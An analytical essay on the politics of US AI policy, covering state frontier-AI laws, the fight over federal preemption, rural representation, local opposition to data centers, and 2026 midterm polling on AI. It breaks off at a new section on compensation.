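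Neglect of rural broadband could still affect attitudes to AI if people compare it with the treatment of data centers. In June 2025, the Trump administration made every state restart its broadband awards, and in July it sped up permits for large data centers. A family that has waited for a broadband line since 2021 could see a nearby data center approved first. Their grievance would be about whose needs the government puts first, so giving them a chatbot subscription wouldn't resolve it.

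It is less clear that AI will lower trust in government as 3G did. 3G brought independent political news to people who had little of it, and most rural Americans already have plenty. A chatbot could raise or lower trust, depending on what it tells people about their government and whether they believe it. The 3G study does show that people's confidence in government can fall while their satisfaction with life stays the same. Similarly, if more rural people used AI, they might like it more, as regular users tend to, without becoming more willing to accept the federal government's decisions about it.

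## Who decides AI policy, and do all places have a say?

At least seven kinds of decision-maker set AI policy in the United States, and a small-town voter can reach some of them far more easily than others. Rural Americans have a strong say over land use and extra weight in the Senate, but almost no say over which models companies build.

### Who decides what

| Who decides | What they decide | How voters can remove them |
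|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Which models to train, and when to release them | They can't |
| Counties, cities and townships | Zoning and site plans for data centers | Local elections |
| State utility commissions | New power plants and lines, and who pays for them | Elections in about ten states; elsewhere through the governor or legislature |
| State legislatures and governors | Safety rules for developers, tax breaks, limits on local zoning | State elections |
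| Congress | National rules, and whether they override state ones | Federal elections |
| The president and federal agencies | Federal permits, model testing, lawsuits against states | Presidential elections |
| Courts | Whether the others acted lawfully | They can't remove federal judges; many states elect their own |

AI companies have the most freedom. In June 2026 the White House set up a voluntary system for the government to check advanced models for cybersecurity risks before release. A company that skips the review breaks no federal law. GovCIO Media & Research's *White House Order Creates Voluntary AI Framework for Developers* reports that the proposed review period shrank from 90 days to 30.

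Utility commissions get less attention than town boards but have more influence on electricity bills. Many rural households buy their electricity from a cooperative, whose elected board sets rates without the commission's approval in many states. Neither commissions nor cooperative boards control the price of wholesale power, which federal regulators oversee. So when supply costs jumped on the PJM grid, households faced higher bills that no state commission had approved in advance.

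### Three states write rules for everyone

The only American safety laws written specifically for frontier AI developers come from California, New York and Illinois. California's, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028, which no other state does, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

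A company can't easily keep separate safety frameworks for different states, so these laws shape products that people use everywhere. The three states have 72 million people, or 21% of the US population, according to the Census Bureau's 2025 estimates. The other 79% of Americans could not vote for the legislators who wrote the laws.

How serious this is depends on the rule. A Wyoming resident loses little, and may gain some safety, when Illinois makes a developer hire an auditor. If a large state delayed or banned a model and the developer responded by withholding it everywhere, people in Wyoming would lose access to it even though their own representatives never voted for the restriction.

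Rural producers have made the same complaint about food. California voters banned the sale of pork from pigs raised in tight pens, although nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, such as Iowa. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). A state may generally set conditions on goods sold within its borders, even if most of the cost falls elsewhere, as long as it doesn't favor its own producers. By that reasoning, the state AI laws look fairly safe in court, but Congress could override them.

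Preemption, in which a federal law or action overrides state or local rules, produces the opposite complaint. Voters in the three states elected the people who passed these laws, and preemption would let senators and representatives from other states cancel those voters' choice.

### The fight over preemption

Republican leaders tried twice in 2025 to get Congress to preempt state AI laws. In May the House approved a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of the budget bill. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas changed the ban so that states could use a $500 million AI infrastructure fund only if they stopped regulating AI for ten years. Democrats and hardline Republicans opposed it. The Texas Tribune (2025) pointed out that Texas could lose its share because its governor had just signed a sweeping AI law.

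Negotiators cut the ban to five years, but in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, introduced the amendment. Her state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. The Senate was less united than the tally suggests, because Cruz himself voted for removal once the ban was sure to lose.

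In November President Trump asked Congress to try again, possibly through the annual defense bill. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, called the proposal "a subsidy to Big Tech", StateScoop reported. Lawmakers left it out, which Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) described as the White House's second major defeat of the year on AI.

Trump then signed an executive order on December 11, which the Federal Register published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it, he told federal agencies to pressure states through lawsuits, new guidance and conditions on federal money. A president can't repeal a state law, and the law firm Baker Botts (2026) notes that the order cancels none.

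The money includes leftover funds from BEAD, the federal broadband program. Trump told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws by March 11, 2026, and to make states with such laws ineligible for those funds. The department had published neither the list nor the funding notice by June, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). If the department follows the order, a state could lose rural development money because of an AI law that its rural residents had little part in passing.

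The order also called for a federal law to override state AI rules, except those on child safety, data center infrastructure and states' own use of AI, as the law firm ZwillGen points out. Under that plan, a county could still reject a data center, but its state might not be able to regulate the models run there.

The Justice Department moved faster. In January it set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and in April it joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against Colorado. The Colorado law regulates AI systems that help make important decisions, such as whom to hire, and is not a frontier safety law. It is the only state law that Trump's order criticized by name, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Proskauer (2026), another law firm, reports that the federal intervention was apparently the first attempt to void a state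 AI law since the order.

### Where Congress stands in December 2026

Congress has still not passed a law on frontier AI. The bills proposed in 2025 would have blocked state rules without putting anything comparable in their place, while the 2026 bills would block state rules and also set federal ones.

In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft House bill that would have overridden state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. After seven weeks of comments, they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would make the largest developers publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents to a new Commerce Department official. It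 would override state laws only on the catastrophic risks it covers, leaving states in charge of child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchasing.

The change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, according to a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objects to the remaining preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the bill after it went to two House committees on July 23.

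Senate negotiators have discussed a bill that would go further. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which summarized a Reuters report in September, the bill would give developers a legal duty to design their products to prevent catastrophes and let the government stop the release of models it judged unsafe. Companies could appeal to a federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. At the time, the negotiators had published no text and disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

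House leaders disagreed on whether Congress should regulate AI. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reports that Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies "don't need the government to tell them to slow it down", while the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called for immediate action.

Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 has to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that members are already preparing. Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan wants a joint committee modeled on the one Congress created for atomic energy in 1946. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats are still debating how to proceed. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026),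 in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the mix of state laws to survive the midterms but think a federal standard is now possible.

### One national rule or fifty

Supporters of a national rule can point out that a model is the same product in every state. If it helps someone make a biological weapon, the victims could live anywhere, so Americans everywhere have a stake in how carefully its developer tests it. Only Congress answers to all of them. The federal government also has classified information about weapons and an office of AI safety researchers in the Commerce Department, which no state can match.

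The more common argument is about cost and confusion. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who sponsored the FRONTIER Act, prefers uniform standards to "a fifty-state patchwork", according to his statement on Capitol Releases. In a letter to the Commerce Department from the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, two Republican members of Congress similarly argued that conflicting state rules threaten American leadership in AI. Their first example was the law in Colorado, Evans's home state.

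This argument is stronger for laws like Colorado's, which can apply to ordinary businesses that use AI, than for frontier laws. The three frontier laws have similar requirements, and New York's covers only developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Those companies can afford to file an incident report in more than one state.

Defenders of state authority point out that states wrote the first AI rules while Congress waited, and that the federal bill would require much the same things, including the audits that Illinois introduced. States can also correct mistakes sooner, which matters because AI may change a great deal during three years of preemption. And lobbyists who want weak rules have a harder job in fifty capitals than in one. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican representative from Kentucky, wrote on X that technology executives write the laws meant to regulate them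 and fund the politicians who pass them. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote.

Much of the disagreement would disappear if Congress set a minimum standard that states could exceed. People in Wyoming would then have a basic protection that their own senators had voted on, and Illinois could keep its audits. But some of the patchwork would remain, so this wouldn't satisfy people who mainly want uniformity. If Congress instead barred states from exceeding the federal standard, the case for preemption would depend on whether that standard was at least as strong as the state rules it replaced.

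### Whose votes weigh more in Congress

Moving the decision to Congress would give rural voters more influence over it, because every state has two senators. In the Census Bureau's 2025 estimates, the 25 smallest states have about 55 million of the country's 342 million people, so half the Senate represents 16% of the population. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so 41 senators can block one. The 21 smallest states have 42 senators and 11% of the population, but they would almost never vote as a bloc, since they include both Vermont and Wyoming.

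Not all small states are rural. Nevada, Rhode Island and Hawaii are among the more urban states, while Texas has more rural residents than any other state but only two senators. The average of the states' rural shares is a better measure of the Senate's rural tilt. In the 2020 census, 20% of Americans lived in rural areas, but the average state was about 28% rural, so rural people count for roughly 1.4 times their share of the population in the Senate. California, New York and Illinois have 21% of the population and 6% of the senators.

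House districts have nearly equal populations, but they can also favor the countryside. In *Why Cities Lose* (2019), the political scientist Jonathan Rodden argues that left-leaning parties waste votes because their supporters are concentrated in cities. Suppose a state has five districts of 100 voters each, and two parties with 250 supporters each. The city party wins the urban district 90 to 10 and loses each of the other four 40 to 60, so it gets half the votes but only one of the five seats. Compact districts around a dense city tend to produce this result even when nobody draws the map unfairly.

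Rodden's mechanism makes a majority more likely for the party that most rural voters support but doesn't guarantee one, as the 2026 midterms showed. It also doesn't guarantee that members of Congress will follow their rural constituents on AI. Most people in the American Communities Project's rural county types want more regulation of AI, while the president whom most rural voters supported wants less. The 99–1 vote suggests that senators from small states don't always side with the White House when it disagrees with their constituents.

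Rural voters have no similar advantage in influencing the companies. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, which Reuters named as the US companies with the most advanced models, all have headquarters in the San Francisco Bay Area, home to about 2% of Americans. A rancher in Nebraska can help elect two senators who could hold up an AI bill, but has no vote on whether any of these companies releases a new model. Until Congress passes a law, rural people's extra seats there give them little control over frontier AI, because the companies make the decisions.

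### What small governments can handle

Local officials have the most direct power over data centers, but in 2023, 57% of those surveyed thought they were unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and another 500 in 2023. In the 2023 survey, 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt adequately informed.

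Many of them were probably thinking of things like AI software for city offices, not a billion-dollar data center. But by the fall of 2026 hundreds of local governments had voted on data center moratoriums, so many officials were making AI policy sooner than they had expected. The survey does not show whether they feel better informed now.

The officials' support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% between the two survey waves, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. The share who expected AI's long-term effects to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. The most likely reason is the release of ChatGPT between the waves, although the survey can't rule out others. Most of the officials (58%) opposed a universal basic income.

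The imbalance in resources is easiest to see in a lawsuit. Saline Township's annual budget is less than $1.4 million. If defending its zoning decision cost $400,000, an invented figure, that would be more than a quarter of the budget. For the developer of a $43 billion project, the same sum is about 0.001% of the project's cost. A township with a good legal case can still settle because it can't afford to lose, or to pay for a long case even if it would win.

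White and colleagues recommend that local leaders find out what happened to jobs, taxes, power and water where the same company has built before, and mention a Penn State Extension guide with questions for developers. This costs little, but a volunteer mayor still has to judge the answers. Some towns address this problem more directly by making the developer pay for engineers and lawyers the town chooses.

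### Who ought to have a say

The all-affected principle, a common standard in democratic theory, holds that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. The political scientist Robert Dahl discussed a version of it in *After the Revolution?* (1970). The principle explains why an AI company that releases a model nationwide without asking anyone seems to lack input legitimacy, and why a township whose land is at stake seems to deserve a vote.

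*Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, a 2007 article by the political philosopher Robert Goodin, argues that the principle, taken literally, would give nearly everybody a vote on nearly everything, because almost any decision might affect almost anyone. Millions of people use the services that run in a large data center, and if they all had an equal vote on where to build it, they could always outvote a host township of under 3,000 people.

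In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argue that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. On this principle, a family living next to a data center site would have much more say about the noise and the farmland than a distant chatbot user, but both would have a similar say about whether a dangerous model should be released at all. Stakes are hard to measure, and people will exaggerate their own, but the principle is still a workable standard for judging how AI policy is decided now.

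Local governments do well on input legitimacy because the people with the most at stake elect the board. But they leave out people farther away who may pay more for electricity, and their process is often weak, with late notice, little expertise and the threat of a lawsuit. Utility commissions have stronger throughput legitimacy because they hold formal hearings and explain their decisions in writing. Their input legitimacy is weaker because the cases are technical, few households take part, and most states don't elect the commissioners.

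State legislatures represent only their own residents, which is defensible for schools or roads but harder to justify for a model that the whole country uses. Congress is the best body to set rules for frontier models, even though the Senate gives voters in small states more weight. Its process has been a bigger problem than its membership, because Republican leaders tried to attach preemption of state AI laws to a budget bill and a defense bill, where it would have passed or failed along with hundreds of unrelated provisions. Obernolte and Trahan's seven weeks of public comment were a clear improvement.

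The president also answers to a national electorate, but Trump put his order on state laws into effect without a vote in Congress, shortly after Congress had declined to pass a similar measure. Courts have almost no input legitimacy, by design. They earn acceptance by hearing both sides in public and giving reasons, but a township or a neighbor benefits only if they can afford a lawyer.

The companies do worst on both counts. Some have consulted the public through citizens' assemblies and similar exercises, but they choose the questions and can ignore the answers. State laws now make the largest developers publish how they manage risks, so outsiders can see part of the process. Nobody outside a company can yet vote, directly or through a representative, on whether it should release a particular model. The Senate negotiators' proposal to let the government block unsafe models would be the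 first to change that nationally, but federal officials and judges would have the final say, rather than any town or state.

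## Could uneven gains and harms turn the public against frontier AI policy?

Voters have already turned against the fast buildout of data centers, but they back safety rules by large margins and tell pollsters they want AI to slow down. The argument that uneven effects will make frontier AI policy lose public consent has six steps: harms fall unevenly, residents notice, they blame AI or the policy behind it, they care enough to vote on it, a party offers them that choice, and officials then reverse or stall the policy. The first step clearly holds, since most planned data centers are rural and most jobs exposed to AI are urban, but the other five are less certain.

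### Wind turbines in Ontario

Uneven local effects have led to a political backlash before, over wind power in Canada. In 2009 the province of Ontario passed a law that guaranteed prices for wind power and stopped towns from using zoning to block turbines. Climate policy had broad support, but the turbines were built in a limited number of rural communities. The political scientist Leah Stokes studied the backlash in *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy* (2016).

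Stokes compared how the governing Liberal Party's vote changed in precincts with and without a proposed or operating turbine. Developers might have picked places that were already turning against the Liberals, which would exaggerate the turbines' effect. So she also used wind speed to predict where turbines would go, because wind speed is unlikely to be related to how a village votes. The Liberals lost between 4 and 10 percentage points near the projects, and the effect reached about 3 kilometers from a turbine. Voters punished only the government responsible for the policy.

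A backlash that local can decide only a close election. Planned data centers would put another 4% of Americans within five miles of one. If a governing party lost 7 points among those people and nothing elsewhere, its national vote would fall by less than 0.3 points. But opposition to data centers now extends far beyond the people who live near them, so it is much less local than the backlash in Ontario was.

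Ontario's villagers also could not vote directly on the turbines. Many Americans can fight a data center at a hearing or in a referendum and still vote for their usual party. If Congress took siting decisions away from towns, they would lose that option, and their situation would be more like Ontario's.

### What people notice and whom they blame

In early 2026, 25% of Americans had heard at least some news of data centers being built in their community and 43% had heard nothing, according to Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), a set of surveys for a climate coalition.

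Attention grew quickly where people had something to vote on. In February the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centers, and residents gathered enough signatures to put the rezonings on the ballot. The developer's deal reportedly fell through over the summer, but voters still overturned all four rezonings in November by about 80%, according to Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026).

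Lundry's tracker lists 47 local measures on data centers, compared with 41 in other tallies, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of the 47. That side averaged 81% of the vote on advisory questions about whether residents wanted data centers and 79% on measures about a specific project, but only 51% on procedural rules that didn't mention data centers.

People object to data centers more because of electricity bills than because of AI. In a late October TrueDot.ai poll of 1,952 registered voters, 23% named higher electricity bills as a concern and 15% named harms from AI. Asked what had affected their vote, 28% cited politicians not listening, compared with 23% who cited the data centers themselves. OpenAI paid for the poll, which is a reason for caution, though it isn't obvious that the company gains from that last result.

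Residents' complaint that they aren't heard matters more for legitimacy than their complaint about bills, because even if a utility lowered its rates, they would still think officials had ignored them. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, told a Newsweek panel that voters felt the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, and weren't angry about any one thing AI had done (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

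### Do they care enough to vote on it?

In polls from the 2026 midterms, the share of voters influenced by AI or data centers ranged from 1% to 57%. Mills reports the last result below, and Lundry reports the others.

| Poll | What voters said about AI or data centers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| TrueDot.ai | Candidates' positions influenced their vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% |
| NBC News exit poll | A crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress | 56% |
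| TrueDot.ai | Influenced their vote, when pollsters first asked whether it had any influence at all | 33% |
| AP Voter Poll | "Crucial" to their vote | about 25% |
| TrueDot.ai | The most important issue in their vote | 3% |
| Cygnal, a Republican firm | What drove their vote | 1% |

Wording explains much of the spread. TrueDot randomly split its sample in half. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced them. It first asked the other half whether the positions had influenced them at all, and asked "how much" only if they said yes. The 24-point gap between the halves comes from people who say an issue had some influence when the question assumes it did, but say it had none when first asked whether it did.

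The 33% is therefore a better estimate than the 57%, though even the 33% includes many people who would have voted the same way anyway. In NBC's exit poll, government corruption (90%) and the cost of living (89%) ranked far above AI and data centers.

A small group can still decide a close race. Suppose 3% of voters, who would otherwise have split evenly, vote only on data centers and favor one party three to one. That party's margin improves by 1.5 points. This is more than Donald Trump's margin in any of the three states that decided the 2016 election, but much less than the roughly five points by which Sherrod Brown won Ohio's Senate seat in 2026.

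Few voters put the issue first, which is a serious objection to the whole argument. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that 3% is far more than anyone would have found in 2024, and that anger about data centers feeds a larger anger about prices. The trend supports the first point. In March, AI ranked 30th of the 40 issues that Blue Rose Research tracked, but it was gaining importance faster than any other. In April, 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centers to be among voters' top three issues, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). Seven months later, more than half of voters told NBC it was a major factor. The questions differ, but staff in both parties seem to have underestimated the issue.

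If public concern about data centers reflects worry about electricity prices, cheaper power could reduce that concern without anyone changing their mind about AI.

### Party loyalty in the places that host data centers

Most people who opposed data centers voted for Democrats in November. But most Republicans also opposed having one in their community, and those who did still voted mainly for Republicans, as CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) shows. Voters can reject a local rezoning and, on the same ballot, support the party that wants the buildout.

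Rural voters are especially unlikely to switch parties. The Associated Press and KFF, a health policy research group, surveyed 2,241 rural voters in August. About six in ten disapproved of President Trump's handling of the economy, yet rural Republicans still trusted their own party more on the cost of living. Only 37% of rural voters thought the Democratic Party respects people like them, compared with 48% for the Republican Party. Swenson, Tribble and Sanders (2026), in *Takeaways*, conclude that Democrats had more to gain from rural Republicans not voting than from their switching parties. Discontent is therefore least likely to change votes in the places that will host most of the new data centers.

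Democrats gained some advantage on data centers. *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports that they led on the issue by 21 points among battleground voters. The poll was for Climate Power, an advocacy group with a stake in the result, but the finding fits the election results. *AI data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions took governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa.

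Evidence that the issue itself won those races is thin. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the next day had records favoring rapid AI adoption. This means little without knowing how many winning Republicans had similar records. If 85% did, 13 out of 15 is about what chance would produce. Reason also points out that Democrats who led with data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It suggests that this was because Republicans had turned against data centers too, so voters saw little difference between the parties on the issue. Alternatively, candidates in harder races may have been more likely to try the issue.

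Voters don't see a clear choice between the parties on AI as a whole. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, in which 23% trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

### Officials moved before the vote

In 2025 governors of both parties were still offering incentives to data center developers, but state politicians didn't wait to lose elections before changing their positions. *The GOP's Data Center Panic* (Elliott, 2026) describes Republicans in Texas, Michigan and Florida changing theirs by August 2026, and ABC News' *Governors' races are being increasingly buffeted by the toxic politics* (2026) found more governors doing the same. The governors who changed position included Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas,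 who still lost, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, who won.

Officials can reverse a policy even when few voters would have switched parties over it. A politician who sees 75% opposition but doesn't know how many opponents will act on it has good reason to move early. This weakens the objections from salience and party loyalty, at least at the state and local level. Those objections hold up better in Washington, where President Trump kept defending data centers through the campaign and said in August that he would "absolutely" want one if he were a mayor or governor (Levy, 2026, *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm*).

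### Losing once and losing repeatedly

A reversal shows that voters have power over a policy. Legitimacy is in greater danger if some of them stop accepting decisions that go against them. *Losers' Consent* (2005), by the political scientist Christopher Anderson and four co-authors, compared voters for winning and losing parties in many democracies and found that the losers were less satisfied with how democracy worked and trusted government less. One defeat usually does limited harm because the losers expect another chance, but acceptance falls when the same people keep losing. Anderson's earlier work with Christine Guillory found that the gap in satisfaction was smaller in countries whose institutions make the winners share power.

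Rural Americans are not permanent losers on AI. The president most of them supported is in office, they have extra weight in the Senate, and opponents of data centers won nearly every local vote in November. Saline Township, whose board voted against a data center and then settled a lawsuit, is closer to a case of permanent loss. If developers routinely overturned such votes in court, residents would learn that winning locally doesn't count. The party most rural voters support will lose control of Congress in January 2027, so rural trust in federal AI rules may fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

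Work on regional decline points to different places. The economic geographer Andrés Rodríguez-Pose argued in *The Revenge of the Places That Don't Matter* (2018) that people in regions with long decline and few prospects vote to punish a system that has written them off. He tested the idea with Lewis Dijkstra and Hugo Poelman in *The Geography of EU Discontent* (2020), which maps votes for parties opposed to European integration in more than 63,000 electoral districts.

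One study found that votes against the EU were mainly associated with local economic and industrial decline, combined with lower employment and a less educated workforce. Many other suspected causes mattered less than expected. The study can't prove that decline caused the votes, since declining places differ from others in many ways. But the EU is a useful comparison for frontier AI policy because it is also a distant rule-maker whose benefits are spread thinly and hard to see.

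If the same holds for AI, lasting anger is more likely in small cities that depend on clerical work, such as Frankfort, Kentucky, than in a farm county that gains a data center and a larger tax base, even if the building is unpopular. Jobs could disappear in those cities, and few residents would be able to object through a referendum.

### What people want from frontier AI policy

The public views frontier AI policy much more favorably than it views data centers. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national Quinnipiac University Poll survey released in late September, found that 73% of adults were at least somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. It also found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI developers "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed them. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful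 systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

Three other polls asked questions on which the parties differ more clearly. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June about American leadership. Fox News (2026) asked voters in May whether the United States should regulate AI with other countries or alone. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) polled 1,000 registered voters for the Democratic-aligned project Navigator.

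| Position | Source | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | Labow | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| There should be more regulation of AI | Russell and colleagues | 60% | 63% | 59% |
| US leadership in AI is extremely or very important | Pew Research Center | 43% | 34% | 54% |
| The US should coordinate AI regulation with other countries | Fox News | 51% | about 60% | about 40% |

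The parties are 4 points apart on regulation and about 20 apart on everything that bears on a slowdown.

These surveys report results by party, and the AP-NORC and Pew summaries also compare age groups, but none of the summaries compares urban and rural respondents. Party differences give a rough idea of what that comparison would show. Suppose again, for illustration, that Republicans make up 60% of partisans in rural areas and 40% in cities. Based on party alone, rural people would be about 4 points less likely than city people to say AI is moving too fast (63% against 67%) and 4 points more likely to care strongly about American leadership (46% against 42%). Rural people also tend to be older, which would widen the gap on leadership, since 56% of people 65 and over care strongly about it and only 26% of those under 30 do.

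Rural distrust of AI works in the opposite direction, and it may be growing. A Fox News poll from late 2025 found 63% of voters extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years, with rises of 10 points among both suburban and rural voters. If those two groups make up around three quarters of the electorate, worry among city voters can hardly have risen. Subgroups in a single poll are small, so the exact figure is unreliable. Still, if party affects support for slowing AI more than it affects worry, a rural resident could easily be more worried about AI than a city resident of the same age but less willing to slow it down.

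### The buildout

All six steps have held for the fast buildout, at least below the federal level. One weakness is built into the policy, because the country can favor data centers in general and still have nowhere to put them. Lundry reports that New Jersey voters in a Stockton University poll split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in their own state and 65% in their own town.

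This also explains why uneven harms could matter even though city and country largely agree. Both oppose hosting a data center, but that doesn't settle where one should go. If every place refuses, a government that wants the buildout has to override some of them, and the easiest to override are rural townships with small legal budgets. Shared opposition could therefore lead to a geographic conflict that doesn't appear in the polls.

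### Safety rules

Safety rules do not directly create the regional harms that could start a public backlash, because their direct costs fall on a handful of companies. If a developer withheld a model because of a rule, the effects could be uneven, but the people who lost most would be heavy users, who are mostly in cities.

Rural distrust should therefore help safety rules more than it hurts them. People who doubt AI and the companies behind it have reason to want limits on both, and 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Even in Aging Farmlands, the county type whose residents are most wary of government, a majority wants more regulation of AI. Nationally, the share who think the government isn't doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

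Distrust could remain a problem after a law passes. If a federal office tested a model and declared it safe, people who trust neither the office nor the company would have little reason to believe the result, so the law wouldn't reassure them even if it worked.

Public neglect threatens safety rules more than public hostility does. The *AI Polling Memo* (2026) from Public Citizen, an advocacy group that favors regulation, cites a finding that 76% of voters, including 71% of Republicans, prefer a candidate who supports regulating AI. But few of them would punish a senator who let a safety bill die in committee. Only 10% of respondents in the TrueDot survey chose data centers as a priority for Washington in 2027, and safety testing is much less visible than data centers. Companies pay close attention to such bills, and the political network Leading the Future started with about $100 million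 in backing.

Congress could also make safety rules unpopular by pairing them with exemptions from local zoning. If a single law created federal safety tests and let developers build data centers without local zoning approval, rural voters who supported the tests would have a reason to oppose the law. Their grievance about data centers would then extend to safety policy. The preemption bills of 2026 do not override local control of land, so for now this is only a risk.

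### A slowdown

Most people say they want AI development to slow down, but pollsters haven't yet asked whether they would accept a real downside to get it. Quinnipiac's question about safety standards mentioned slower development, but most respondents wanted AI to slow down anyway, so that was hardly a drawback to them.

A slowdown in AI would mainly hurt the places that gain from it now, rather than those the buildout hurts. San Francisco, San Jose and Seattle would be hurt first, along with counties that had already approved a data center and budgeted for the tax revenue. Rural places that were fighting a data center would be relieved.

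Many of the downsides of slowing AI development would be hard to notice, since nobody can point to the medical treatment that would have arrived two years earlier. Losing the AI race to China would be much more visible. Trump gives that risk as his main reason for refusing to slow down, even though leaders of the AI companies have asked for a slowdown (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). But according to Pew, 36% of Americans already think China is ahead in AI and only 12% think the United States is, so news of a Chinese lead might shock the public less than politicians assume.

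Partisanship is the more immediate threat to support for a slowdown. A slowdown would probably require an international agreement, and about six in ten Republicans oppose such agreements even for ordinary AI regulation. If a Democratic Congress passed a slowdown over a Republican president's objections, rural Republicans who now say AI is moving too fast would hear a president they trust call it surrender. Some would change their answer, as voters in both parties did on trust in AI when the White House changed hands. The buildout has lost the most public support so far, but a slowdown seems the policy most likely to lose the support it has today.

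### If the white-collar cities revolt first

The first serious public backlash against AI could start in cities, since most jobs exposed to AI are there and unemployment claims from exposed workers have already risen in the Bay Area. Democrats, who dominate the big cities, are 22 points more likely than Republicans to say AI is moving too fast. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, told the Newsweek panel that even skilled programmers among Stanford students were worried about losing out to AI.

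Uneven gains and harms hadn't turned the public against frontier AI policy by late 2025. Russell and colleagues found that college graduates, white-collar workers and people in households earning over $100,000 viewed AI more favorably than others did. A March survey deck from Blue Rose Research (2026) suggests why. Although 79% of voters worried that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI job losses, the researchers concluded that people didn't see the threat as immediate. Office workers may like AI only until it threatens their own jobs, and opinion in the cities could then change quickly.

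An urban revolt would be about jobs and would probably demand protection for workers, stricter rules or a slower pace. It would threaten the buildout and strengthen support for the other two policies. It could also join the rural revolt. Ranchers and environmental groups already work together against data centers, and people outside offices also fear losing work. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Alden, Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry about AI is job losses, including his own, and that he can picture self-driving trucks running on Interstate 35 around the clock.

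## Do compensation and participation make people accept a policy that costs them?

Compensation and participation both help a little, though less than their supporters hoped. In some studies compensation softened the political reaction to job losses and regional decline, and in others it made no difference. People tend to see a decision as fairer if they could speak before it was made, but those who lose still care mostly about the loss itself.

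If some people in a country gain $100 billion from AI and others lose $20 billion, the winners can cover those losses and still be $80 billion ahead. Political economists' compensation hypothesis is that people will put up with open trade or new machines if they can count on help when they lose out, so losers' consent would depend partly on money.

### Help for people who lose their jobs

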